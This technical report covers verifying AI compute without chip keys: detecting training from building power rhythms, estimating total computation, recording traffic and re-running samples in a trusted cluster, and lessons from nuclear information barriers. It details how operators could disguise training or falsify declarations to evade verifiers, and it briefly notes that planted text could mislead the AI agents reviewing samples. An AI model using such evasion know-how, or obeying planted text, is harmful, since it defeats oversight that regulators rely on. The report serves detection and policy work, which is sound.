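Even a perfect detector would identify only what each chip is doing. It would correctly report inference on chips generating synthetic data or attempts at reinforcement learning tasks, even though that work helps train a model. To learn whether a whole building is training a model, a verifier needs readings from many chips or a measurement of the building's total power use.

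## Telling training from inference at the building's power meter

A verifier could meter the whole building's electricity supply instead of fitting and sealing a probe on every chip. Such a meter might take ten readings a second, compared with ten million for the chip probe, and it measures the combined power of all the chips. Its readings don't show the brief dip in power during a weight update, but they can still show the rhythm of a large training run, because thousands of chips raise and lower their power at the same time.

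### Why training makes a building's power swing

In a synchronous training run, no chip can start the next iteration until the slowest chip has finished its share of the batch and all have exchanged gradients. Chips draw close to their maximum power while calculating and much less while exchanging data. *EasyRider* (2026), which describes a power supply for AI racks, reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80 per cent within milliseconds.

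These drops add up because they coincide. If 10,000 chips each swing by 500 watts at the same time, the building's power swings by 5 megawatts (MW). If the same chips fluctuate independently, most rises and falls cancel. The building's typical fluctuation is then only about 50 kilowatts, because it grows with the square root of the number of chips.

Meta saw power swings "on the order of tens of megawatts" while training Llama 3.1, according to a company report quoted in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025). The paper puts the cluster at 24,000 H100s and 30 MW. If each chip's draw fell 80 per cent from its rated 700 watts, the cluster's draw would fall by about 13 MW. Google's engineers also measured swings of tens of megawatts. These can repeat every few seconds for weeks or months, according to *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan,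 2025).

Servers that answer users' requests do not wait for one another. Each adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so a rise in one server's power draw often coincides with a fall in another's. A single server's power draw can still follow a regular cycle, as in some of the recordings by Wang and colleagues, but such cycles should largely cancel in the building's total unless something synchronises the servers.

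### A simulated data centre

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a verifier could detect this rhythm from outside. It used a simulated data centre because companies do not publish measurements of whole facilities. The training load was adapted from a model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which used published measurements to study power grid stability. In this model, an iteration takes between two-thirds of a second and two seconds. Calculation takes up 55 to 80 per cent of that time, and power falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange.

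One large job uses 90 per cent of the simulated AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector has to tell whether the large job is training or inference.

The iteration rate of a real training run varies because one slow part delays every chip. Overheated chips or congested links can slow a run by tens of per cent for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore made the large job's iteration rate vary over time.

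A simple detector looks for a peak in the spectrum, which shows how much of the fluctuation occurs at each frequency. A steady cadence of 0.9 iterations per second produces a narrow peak at 0.9 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). If the cadence changes during the recording, the peak spreads over many frequencies and disappears.

### Following a line that moves

The detector borrows a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each. It then searches 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz for a strong line that moves only slowly from frame to frame. A candidate path consists of one frequency from each frame, and the recording's score is that of the best path:

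*V* = (1/*N*) × max [ Σ *L*(*j*, *k*ⱼ) − *λ* Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| ]

- *N* is the number of frames. Dividing by it makes recordings of different lengths comparable.
- *k*ⱼ is the position of the path in frame *j*, counted in steps of one-sixteenth of a hertz.
- *L*(*j*, *k*ⱼ) is the contrast at that position. It is the natural logarithm of the power there divided by the median power across the band in the same frame.
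- |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| is the number of steps the path moves between two frames, and *λ* is the penalty per step, set to 1.
- "max" means the highest total that any path achieves.

A line ten times as strong as the median has a contrast of 2.3, so a path that stays on it throughout scores 2.3. If the line shifts by one step 12 times, the penalty is 12 ÷ 36 and the score is still about 2.0. Inference also produces strong points by chance, but at unrelated frequencies in successive frames, so a path either incurs penalties for jumping between them or has less contrast. In one example, simulated inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

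There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, because in each frame it keeps only the best path leading to each of the 23 frequencies.

Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run triggered it. The tracker then found every training run when the cadence wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96 per cent at 1.5 Hz, the largest wander they tested. A test for a peak at one fixed frequency found 98 per cent of runs with a steady cadence, 59 per cent with 0.1 Hz of wander and 23 per cent with 0.4 Hz.

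They also built a near-optimal test that uses the average spectra of both kinds of load, which a real verifier would not have. It detected every run, so a better detector could gain at most four percentage points against an operator who is not hiding.

### The slowest meter that works

In the simulation, the meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Averaging over a full second reduced detection just as much, because each average then covered a whole cycle of high and low power in a typical training run and so barely changed between readings.

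Two readings a second may be too few for real equipment, because many meters filter out fast changes. Without such a filter, a cycle faster than half the reading rate appears at a false, lower frequency. At two readings a second, for example, a cadence of 1.4 Hz appears at 0.6 Hz, where the tracker still finds it. The filters are there to prevent these false frequencies, so a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

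The operator's own power records may be too coarse to tell training from inference, so a verifier would need its own sealed meter. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, where the power-control system averages its readings over seven seconds.

As with the chip probe, inspectors can avoid cryptographic keys by collecting the readings in person, ideally every day. Four readings a second, at four bytes each, add up to about half a gigabyte a year.

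### What hiding achieves and what it costs

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm of training's power draw, at 46 settings in total, against a tracker, assuming the operator knows how it works. The tracker detected training in at least 95 per cent of five-minute windows at 43 of the settings. The disguises made fixed-frequency tests miss up to 88 per cent of windows, in one case without slowing the training at all.

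Two disguises hid more than half of the windows from the tracker. Neither slows the chips, but both increase the computation the operator needs to train a model to the same quality.

| Outcome | Disguise hiding 55% of windows | Disguise hiding 73% of windows |
|---|---|---|
| Runs caught within one hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
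| Extra computation needed | 267% | 93% |

The more effective disguise also adds less training time, so the smaller increase is the relevant one. Adjusting the training settings to suit the disguise reduced the increase further, to 81 per cent, so a 29-day run would take 52 days on the same chips. A company might find this delay prohibitive, but a state that considered the model vital to its security might not.

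The overhead of a disguise is uncertain because it was measured on a model with 30 million weights, and Llama 3.1 405B is 13,500 times larger. A standard formula for the efficiency of large batches predicted an overhead of 163 per cent for the first disguise, far below the measured 267, so it is a poor guide to the overhead at full scale. An operator might also have to defeat chip-level probes, and nobody has tested whether one disguise would work against both the probes and the power meter.

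### From five-minute windows to a daily verdict

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per window, a compliant data centre would trigger about three alarms a day, too many for a verifier to investigate. The daily verdict therefore combines the evidence from all the windows.

The verifier first collects 5,000 windows known to contain no large training run. If *m* of them score at least as high as the new window, then

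*p* = (1 + *m*) ÷ 5,001, and *e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*).

A small *p* means that honest windows rarely score so high. For *p* = 0.01, *e* is 5, and for an ordinary window with *p* = 0.5, it is 0.71. The verifier multiplies the *e* values together throughout the day and raises the alarm when the product passes 1,000.

At an honest site *e* averages 1, so the product behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and never borrows has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below 0.1 per cent however long the verifier watches. An undisguised run can raise the alarm within ten minutes, because two windows that outscore all 5,000 honest ones give a product of 1,250.

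The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days, which is consistent with the intended rate. But that rate is guaranteed only if the windows are independent, and at a real site they may not be, just as repeated alarms from one chip are not independent.

Watching for longer would not catch many more of the disguised runs. Of 200 runs with the more effective disguise, 26 went undetected for a day, and in 25 of those the product did not tend to grow. Changing the tracker to add up all paths, instead of taking only the best, raised detection of that disguise from 28 to 36 per cent of windows. Kimpson and colleagues did not report a daily verdict for that version.

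### Other loads with the same rhythm

Other work can produce the same pattern of power use as training. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues gave three classifiers more features of the signal than the tracker uses. All three separated training from ordinary inference perfectly, but they also mislabelled five other loads as training in at least 97 per cent of recordings. These loads included inference requests arriving in regular bursts, a repetitive program unrelated to AI, and a power controller switching up and down.

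Some of this would happen at honest sites. On a real A100, the card's power management produced a cycle between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. The cycles of thousands of cards should mostly cancel out, but a company that runs a large set of test questions through a model may create a shared rhythm. Gravitational-wave researchers keep a list of the frequencies at which their instruments produce spectral lines, and a verifier could keep a similar list for each building. An operator who knew the list could set its training cadence to a listed frequency.

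An alarm is therefore a reason to ask what the building was running and to check some chips more closely. The rules may also allow small training runs, whose lines look the same as those of large ones. To judge a run's size, a verifier needs an estimate of total computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same researchers, studies such estimates.

### Slow and loosely synchronised training

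The tracker searches for cadences between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. Llama 3.1 405B, the best-known historical example, took 6.2 seconds per batch, a cadence of 0.16 Hz, so its main line would fall outside that band. An abrupt cycle also produces weaker lines at multiples of its frequency, so the tracker might find Llama's at 0.32 or 0.48 Hz, but nobody has tested this. The verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames, but would then need longer recordings too, because a five-minute recording contains only eight 64-second frames.

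Training is harder to detect when the chips don't share a common rhythm. In the classifier test, the three classifiers identified between 47 and 100 per cent of recordings of a loosely synchronised run. The low-communication methods that operators might use to get round a bandwidth limit could also make training harder to detect. Each pod of chips keeps its own rhythm, but pods that exchange updates only every 100 steps do not have to start each step together. If the 78 pods of 128 chips in a 10,000-chip cluster drift out of step, their combined power swing is only about nine times that of one pod, instead of 78 times. Metering each pod separately would avoid this loss.

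Operators may make training less synchronous for reasons unrelated to verification. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia urge developers to find less synchronous training methods that protect the power grid. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data-centre power systems, also describes staggering work across servers to keep their power draw from oscillating together.

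### Batteries and power smoothing

Power swings can damage equipment. In a large training job recorded by Choukse and colleagues, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, close to frequencies at which generator shafts and long transmission lines naturally oscillate. Repeated swings at such a frequency can build up a dangerous vibration. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that, according to an interviewee, gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site developed cracks, and that the site installed batteries to reduce the strain. In *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, advises large sites to minimise variability through software and hardware.

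Operators can smooth the load in software, in the chip or in the power supply. Meta's software fills the pauses in training with dummy calculations to keep the chip's power up. Google's compiler schedules work so that the chip's activity is more even. Nvidia's GB200 has a built-in minimum power level. A battery or a special rack power supply can store energy during the pauses and release it during the calculations.

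| Method | Reported effect on swings | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy calculations (Ardestani and colleagues) | Removed completely on a large cluster | Under 3% of performance |
| Compiler scheduling (Gan and Ranganathan) | Reduced by nearly half | Under 1% of performance, slightly more power |
| Minimum power level on the chip (Choukse and colleagues) | About 20% of rated power remains | 10.5% more energy in a simulation |
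| Storage in the rack (*EasyRider*) | Spread over 30 seconds or more | Extra hardware |

Partial smoothing may not matter much to a verifier, because partly filling the pauses never hid a run from the tracker in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues. They did not model a completely flat load, but they accept that it would leave nothing to detect. Meta's result is therefore the most serious challenge to the method. An operator could remove the visible swings while losing less than 3 per cent of performance, whereas the best disguise in the simulation required 93 per cent more computation.

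A verifier can work around a battery by placing a meter between the battery and the chips, where the load still swings. A meter on the battery would also work, since the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier needs many meters instead of one. Moving the meter does not help against dummy calculations, because they keep the chip's own power draw steady. Chip-level probes might still detect the weight update, but nobody has published a test with dummy calculations running.

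Nobody has published the share of data centres that smooth their load. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests smoothing is common among the largest companies and patchy elsewhere. Besides Google and Meta, Oracle runs its own smoothing software on real training jobs, according to Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*. S&P Global (2026) lists battery projects, finished or under construction, at both Colossus sites and at Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The energy news outlet Latitude Media reports that data centres have accounted for the vast majority of demand for batteries on customers' premises since 2025.

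Even so, several of the more than three dozen power experts Bloomberg interviewed told Malik that new data centres install too little smoothing equipment. Some batteries wore out within months or even weeks. Oracle says Nvidia's built-in smoothing feature lasts one to two years, depending on use. Power swings still reach the grid. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes "significant oscillations that occur in seconds" from large computing loads. A building meter would probably detect ordinary training at many sites today, but pressure from grid operators to smooth power use is likely to reduce that number.

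### A field test

The decisive experiment would put an independent meter on a real cluster of thousands of chips. Kimpson and colleagues plan such a study but do not yet have the hardware. Wang and colleagues intend to add whole-facility measurements and training across several servers to their dataset.

Other data may come from the grid. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (May 2026) asks power companies to install continuous recorders at data centres and to collect information on each site's use, including whether it does AI training or inference, but compliance is voluntary. If the recorders take at least four readings a second, matching their data to logs of chip activity would give a first check on the simulation.

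A full test should begin with several weeks of varied inference, including large batch jobs, to measure false alarms. The operator would then train models of different sizes, with tight and loose synchronisation and with smoothing switched on and off. A separate team should try to hide some of these runs. Meters at the grid connection, on the chips' side of any battery and on a single pod would show where the signal disappears. The analysts should set their threshold beforehand and not be told which days include training.

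One building is enough to measure detection but not to confirm a very low false-alarm rate. To be 95 per cent confident that an honest site causes an alarm on fewer than one day in 1,000, the verifier would need about 3,000 site-days without an alarm, such as 100 buildings for a month. The runs with dummy calculations matter most because, if the tracker misses those, a building meter can expose training only where the operator leaves the dummy-calculation software off or an agreement forbids it.

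## Estimating how much computation was done

A building's power meter may reveal that training took place, but not how large the run was. To find out, a verifier needs compute accounting, which means estimating how much computation a facility did over a period and comparing the total with what the operator declared. Classifying the workload shows only what kind of work the chips did. An operator could pass that check by truthfully reporting that a hall did only training, yet leave half of the training out of the declared total.

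Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the operator has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier can count chip-hours and assume that the operator used them efficiently, convert measured electricity into operations, or match the power signature of each chip-hour to declared work. Inspectors who collect the power readings in person need no cryptographic keys.

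### Chip-hours and utilisation

Chip-hours are the easiest quantity to measure. A meter on each server's power supply shows when the chips are active. Without meters, an inspector can assume that every chip in the hall ran continuously.

To convert chip-hours into operations, the verifier also needs the chips' utilisation, the share of their theoretical top speed that they reach in practice. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, gives the formula

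*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *C* is the computation, *N* the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the peak speed of one chip and *U* the average utilisation. Take 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and run them for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds. At 30 per cent utilisation they do 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and at 50 per cent 1.3 × 10²⁵.

Chips fall short of their top speed because they wait for data from memory and for earlier steps to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilisation in language-model training at 20 to 60 per cent. Baker and colleagues report a range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent across all kinds of work.

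Declared work is easier to convert into operations. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. For inference, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the standard figure of two, counting only the weights active for that token. These formulas are fairly accurate. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple training formula, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, with a detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

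The verifier can then calculate how many chip-hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation).

If the operator in the example declares 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations and the verifier assumes 50 per cent utilisation, the declared work would have needed 4.3 million chip-hours. The chips were active for 7.2 million, which leaves 2.9 million unexplained. That is equivalent to 4,000 chips running for the whole month.

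The operator may be honest but have inefficient software that reaches only 30 per cent utilisation. Or it may have reached 50 per cent and used the spare time for a secret run of 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A verifier that assumed 30 per cent would conclude that the declared work filled every hour, and would miss the secret run. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a high utilisation, although this causes false alarms at honest but inefficient sites.

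### How large a hidden run fits in the gap

The table shows how long an operator would need to reach various thresholds if it declared 30 per cent utilisation, achieved 50 per cent and used the difference for a secret run.

| Operations | Rule | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU: one mark of a general-purpose model | 14 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues: training banned | 6 days | 14 hours |
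| 10²⁵ | EU: presumption of systemic risk | 58 days | 6 days |
| 10²⁶ | California: frontier model | 19 months | 58 days |

Two of these thresholds have legal force for frontier AI. Enforcement of most of the EU's rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). California's threshold of 10²⁶ covers the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that New York amended its own law in March 2026 to align it with California's.

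These laws count the computation used for one model, whereas a meter measures all the electricity a building uses. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private training samples and keeps ten must count the computation for all 100. It doesn't have to count safety tests, failed experiments or calculations that chips repeat to save memory. The meter reading includes the electricity for these, so a verifier has to subtract them before applying the EU threshold.

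The guidelines also accept estimates accurate to within 30 per cent. A company that honestly reports 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations may have used 1.01 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold for systemic risk. A treaty would need a stricter reporting standard, or the permitted error in the declaration would add to the error in the measurement.

### From electricity to operations

Instead of assuming a utilisation, the verifier can start from the chips' measured power:

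total operations = ∫ *P*(*t*) × *E*(*M*(*t*)) d*t*.

Here *P*(*t*) is the power at time *t* in watts, or joules per second, and *E* is the chips' efficiency in operations per joule. *E* depends on *M*(*t*), a set of other measurements such as the chips' temperature. The integral adds up power times efficiency over the whole period.

If the 10,000 chips draw an average of 600 watts each, they use 1.56 × 10¹³ joules in 30 days, or about 4.3 gigawatt-hours. That is enough for 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations at 500 billion operations per joule, or 1.3 × 10²⁵ at 833 billion. The same electricity reading is therefore compatible with both totals in the example, and the verifier has only replaced an assumption about utilisation with one about energy efficiency.

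Efficiency is hard to estimate because chips also use energy to move data and lose some as heat even when idle. It also changes with clock speed. In the textbook case, where power rises with the cube of clock speed, a chip slowed to 80 per cent draws about half as much power and does 56 per cent more operations per joule. Real savings are smaller, but an operator could still get more computation from the same electricity by slowing its chips.

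The number format matters even more. Erben and colleagues note that current chips typically do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the EU counts an operation the same in either format. If the chips in the example could use 8-bit numbers and still reach 50 per cent utilisation, they would do 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the month. That exceeds the declared 7.8 × 10²⁴ by nearly twice the EU threshold. Whichever estimation method it uses, a verifier that does not know the format has to allow for the faster one.

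Chips also repeat some operations. To save memory, training software can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. NVIDIA's *Activation Recomputation* notes that repeating whole layers in this way adds a lot of computation. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight and token, so full recomputation raises the total from six to eight.

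Engineers therefore use two measures of utilisation. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the six useful operations, and hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts all eight. A run with an MFU of 30 per cent would have an HFU of 40 per cent. Power depends on all the operations, so the verifier has to scale up the declared work before comparing it with the energy estimate:

hardware operations accounted for = declared useful operations × (HFU ÷ MFU).

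With full recomputation, 7.8 × 10²⁴ declared useful operations would account for 1.04 × 10²⁵ hardware operations. But an operator could falsely claim to repeat work, which would free 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations for a secret run. The safest rule is to accept no repeated work. Baker and colleagues warn that this would make training substantially less efficient, but it would have little effect on inference, which normally repeats no work.

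### Matching power to declared work

Power signatures can help when an honest operator is simply slow. The verifier runs part of the declared program on similar chips that it controls, records the pattern of power use, and looks for that pattern in the operator's building:

chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours with the signature of verified work.

If the program really reaches only 30 per cent utilisation, it should reach about the same on the verifier's chips, and all 7.2 million chip-hours would be explained. Matching also guards against an operator who finds a faster training method than the verifier thought possible, because that method would probably have a different signature.

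However, an operator might run the declared job in fewer hours than declared, then do other work for the rest of the month while reproducing the declared job's expected signature. Baker and colleagues leave open whether this is feasible. The verifier's own chips may also be untrustworthy if their manufacturer is helping the operator cheat.

### What changes the margin of error

Power meters close to the chips give better estimates. If a building draws 10 megawatts and the verifier knows only that cooling and electrical losses add 20 to 40 per cent to the computers' power, the computers may be using from 7.1 to 8.3 megawatts. In a month when the chips did 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, about 2 × 10²⁴ operations could go undetected because of that uncertainty alone. Putting a meter on each rack removes most of the uncertainty, and 10,000 chips in racks of 72 would need 139 meters. Measuring every chip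 would be more precise, but Baker and colleagues think it might require redesigning the servers.

Better software at honest sites also narrows the gap between actual and assumed utilisation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could give operators technical assistance, and perhaps money, to close it. If honest operators reached 45 per cent utilisation and the verifier assumed 50, the unexplained share of chip-hours would fall from 40 per cent to 10. A secret run on the 10,000 chips would then need nearly eight months to reach 10²⁵ operations, instead of 58 days.

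Some inefficiency is justified. A chatbot company may leave its chips partly idle so that users get quick answers, and customers could confirm the speed. Hardware faults are a less convincing explanation for low utilisation. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the frequent chip failures in Meta's Llama 3 training reduced utilisation by only about 1 per cent.

An operator with several generations of chips has another way to cheat, because some chips are better suited to training and others to inference. Suppose that in a month an older chip could do 100 units of training or 200 of inference, and a newer chip 200 units of training or 100 of inference. The operator declares 100 units of training on the older chip and 100 of inference on the newer one, and both figures are consistent with the chips' power use. In reality, the older chip did 200 units of inference and the newer one did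 200 of training, so the operator has 100 undeclared units of each. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier reject declarations in which a simple swap of work between chips would have produced more.

Computation for work unrelated to AI is harder to estimate because the formulas based on weights and tokens do not apply to, for example, a weather simulation. The operator could move such work to ordinary processors, or the two sides could agree on a separate check for each large program. The scale of the claimed work can also be informative. Baker and colleagues would be suspicious of an AI company that claimed to spend $1 billion on computing for weather simulations.

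Measuring for longer reduces only some of these errors. If monthly estimates had independent random errors of 10 per cent, the error in a full year's total would be about 3 per cent. But a wrong assumption about utilisation would recur every month, so the hidden computation would accumulate.

Compute accounting is therefore better at finding an operator that hides half of its computation than one that hides a twentieth. The same margin of error can also hide more computation in a larger fleet. A 10 per cent margin can hide 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations a month on 10,000 chips, but 1.3 × 10²⁶ on a million chips, which is more than California's threshold. Baker and colleagues expect methods with such wide margins to be most useful early in an agreement, because the computation needed for a given capability is falling while the supply of chips grows. They give no measured error for any of the three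 approaches, and they list predicting the best achievable utilisation as an open research problem.

### Declarations that add up but are false

A declaration can account for all of a data centre's computation and still be false. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who says that 80 per cent of the computation is inference and 20 per cent is training, when all of it is training one model. If the 10,000 chips did 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, the declared training would be only 2.6 × 10²⁴, well below the EU threshold. The developer could also present one long training run as several unrelated ones, each below the threshold.

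An operator who has done secret work can also inflate the rest of its declaration to fill the gap. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- It can declare the same job several times. The verifier can search for near-duplicates and limit how many it accepts.
- It can submit code full of unnecessary calculations that the chips never performed. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest trick to counter, since somebody has to inspect the code.
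- It can declare answers from a large model that it actually predicted by cheaper means. The verifier can ask for the model's intermediate results as well as its answers.

Some false claims are obviously implausible. An operator that attributes 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations to a chatbot with 100 billion active weights is claiming that the chatbot processed about 39 trillion tokens in a month, and the operator's sales records should show customers for those tokens.

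Comparing several of the operator's own figures is a weak test. Erben and colleagues propose that EU regulators compare an estimate based on chip-hours with one based on model size, and perhaps with a third based on energy use. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and they give a difference of more than a factor of ten as an example of an implausible mismatch. They accept that the comparison would not detect fraud, because the operator supplies all the figures.

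The verifier therefore has to check the declared work itself, for instance by re-running samples of it. Compute accounting strengthens that check, because faking the records of a training run can take a lot of computation, and an operator whose chip-hours are nearly all accounted for has little computation left for faking them.

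## Checking what was computed without keys

Two models of the same size need about the same number of chips, the same bandwidth and the same power. An operator with permission to run a tested model could therefore run an untested one instead, and no chip count, cable limit or power meter would reveal the swap. Training data is even harder to check this way, because a chip does the same arithmetic whether or not the text is permitted. An operator could also submit a cautious model for safety testing and give its customers a different one.

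Many of the rules that states might want concern what was computed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, lists several, including approval of every model before use and a ban on using AI for fraud or covert influence campaigns. It argues that total computation and the split between training and inference reveal too little about compliance with such rules, so a verifier needs evidence of individual jobs. A chip with keys could supply that evidence as a signed attestation. Without keys, a verifier can record what goes into and out of the machines, then repeat some of the work to check whether it gives the recorded result.

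### Recording the traffic

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Its simplest component is an optical splitter, made by fusing two glass fibres so that some of the light enters each. It contains no electronics, and either side can inspect it under a microscope. Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping every link between a data centre and the outside world, at a point where the operator's equipment has already decrypted customers' messages. Inspectors would seal the taps and check that no other links exist.

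The record would be large but affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 GPUs that each write 2,000 tokens per second, with about 200 bytes of packaging per token:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 GB/s.

That is about 1,260 petabytes a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, storage would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately high, because the packaging is repetitive and would compress well. Nobody has measured the real cost, because the device exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled 39 megabits per second, about 1/8,000 of the full flow.

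The operator keeps the record on site, and the verifier needs to be sure that nobody alters it. In the published design, the tap sends hashes of the traffic to the verifier. Instead of using hashes, the two sides could lock the drives that hold the record in a store that neither can open alone.

Traffic inside a cluster is much harder to record. According to Baker and colleagues, links between servers carry around 100 GB/s, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, and links between individual chips are faster still. A verifier could keep only random samples of this traffic. Taps at the edge of the building are more practical, but they would miss a secret training run until its results left the building. The verifier would still need compute accounting to limit what the chips could do in the meantime.

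### Re-running random samples

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question on Monday, and the verifier checks the answer on Friday. Adapted to a jointly guarded record, Cankaya's procedure would work as follows:

1. On Monday the tap copies the question and answer along with all the other traffic. The operator keeps a log of which model, software and settings produced each part of it.
2. On Friday the verifier selects parts of the record at random, for instance with dice.
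3. The operator takes those parts, the matching log entries and the model's weights to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides guard and that has no network connection.
4. The cluster runs the declared model on the question and compares the result with the recorded answer.
5. A program approved by both sides checks whether the job was allowed, for example whether the model is on the approved list.
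6. The cluster reports only the result, such as "pass".

The same procedure can check whether the deployed model is the one that was tested for safety. The cluster runs the safety test on a set of weights and stores those weights. If they later reproduce the answers that customers received, the customers were using the tested model. The sampling works as it does for chip counts, so 3,000 checks give a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator who uses another model for one answer in 1,000.

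Checking how customers use a model is harder, because someone has to judge whether, say, a batch of emails was part of a fraud. Cankaya suggests AI agents inside the cluster could read the samples. An operator might plant text in the record to mislead the agents, and Cankaya lists their resistance to such attacks as an open problem.

Repeating a training run takes more computation than repeating a single answer, so the verifier re-runs only the work between two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If a run on 10,000 chips lasts 29 days and the operator saves 1,000 checkpoints, each interval covers about 42 minutes. A trusted cluster with 100 chips of the same speed would need about 70 hours to repeat one interval. Saving checkpoints more often would shorten the intervals but take up more storage.

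### Protecting secrets with rooms and guards

The trusted cluster handles the operator's most valuable secrets on computers that the verifier has to trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply, guard and run the computers, while people trusted by the operator control the room around them. These people would block outgoing cables and radio waves, perhaps with a large Faraday cage, watch what appears on the screens, and check that nobody leaves with a storage device. One of them might take a bribe, but the operator already accepts that risk in its own data centres.

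Limiting the output to "pass" or "fail" gives further protection, because each result carries only one bit. Even at a million checks a day, leaking the 810 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 405B would take almost 18,000 years. Small secrets are more exposed, because a verifier who could choose any question might learn an important training setting from a few dozen yes-or-no answers. Both sides therefore have to approve the questions beforehand. Cankaya points out that a deliberate machine failure could also leak a bit, so both sides need to limit the number of faults.

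### Information barriers in nuclear inspections

In nuclear inspection, an information barrier is a system that measures something secret and displays only an agreed result. *Information Barriers* (Close, MacArthur and Nicholas, 2001) traces the idea to uranium enrichment plants in the early 1980s. The six countries with gas-centrifuge technology wanted the IAEA to check their plants without learning how the centrifuges worked. Inspectors measured the uranium in pipes outside the centrifuge hall with an instrument that displayed whether it had confirmed low-enriched uranium. Its operators erased the data after each session.

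In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began working on a similar system for plutonium from dismantled weapons. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes radiation detectors and simple computers in shielded enclosures. The system checked whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether the mass exceeded an agreed threshold. If anyone opened the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate device cut the power, which wiped the memory.

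American experts demonstrated two prototypes, in 1999 and 2000, and found them hard to troubleshoot. Some faults occurred only in secure mode, when the equipment gave no diagnostic information, so engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Inspectors also could not calibrate the equipment on real weapon parts, whose properties were secret. Langner and colleagues concluded that one of the greatest challenges was gaining confidence that the system worked properly. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* warns that information barriers are particularly likely to give a feeling of security without actual security. A trusted cluster that reports only "pass" raises the same doubt, and its computers are far more complex than a plutonium detector.

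### Comparing warheads without measuring them

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston tried to reduce the need for information barriers because they are hard to certify and authenticate. In mathematics, a zero-knowledge proof shows someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Their physical version, published in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), compares a warhead with a reference warhead that inspectors believe to be genuine, perhaps because they chose it from a deployed missile.

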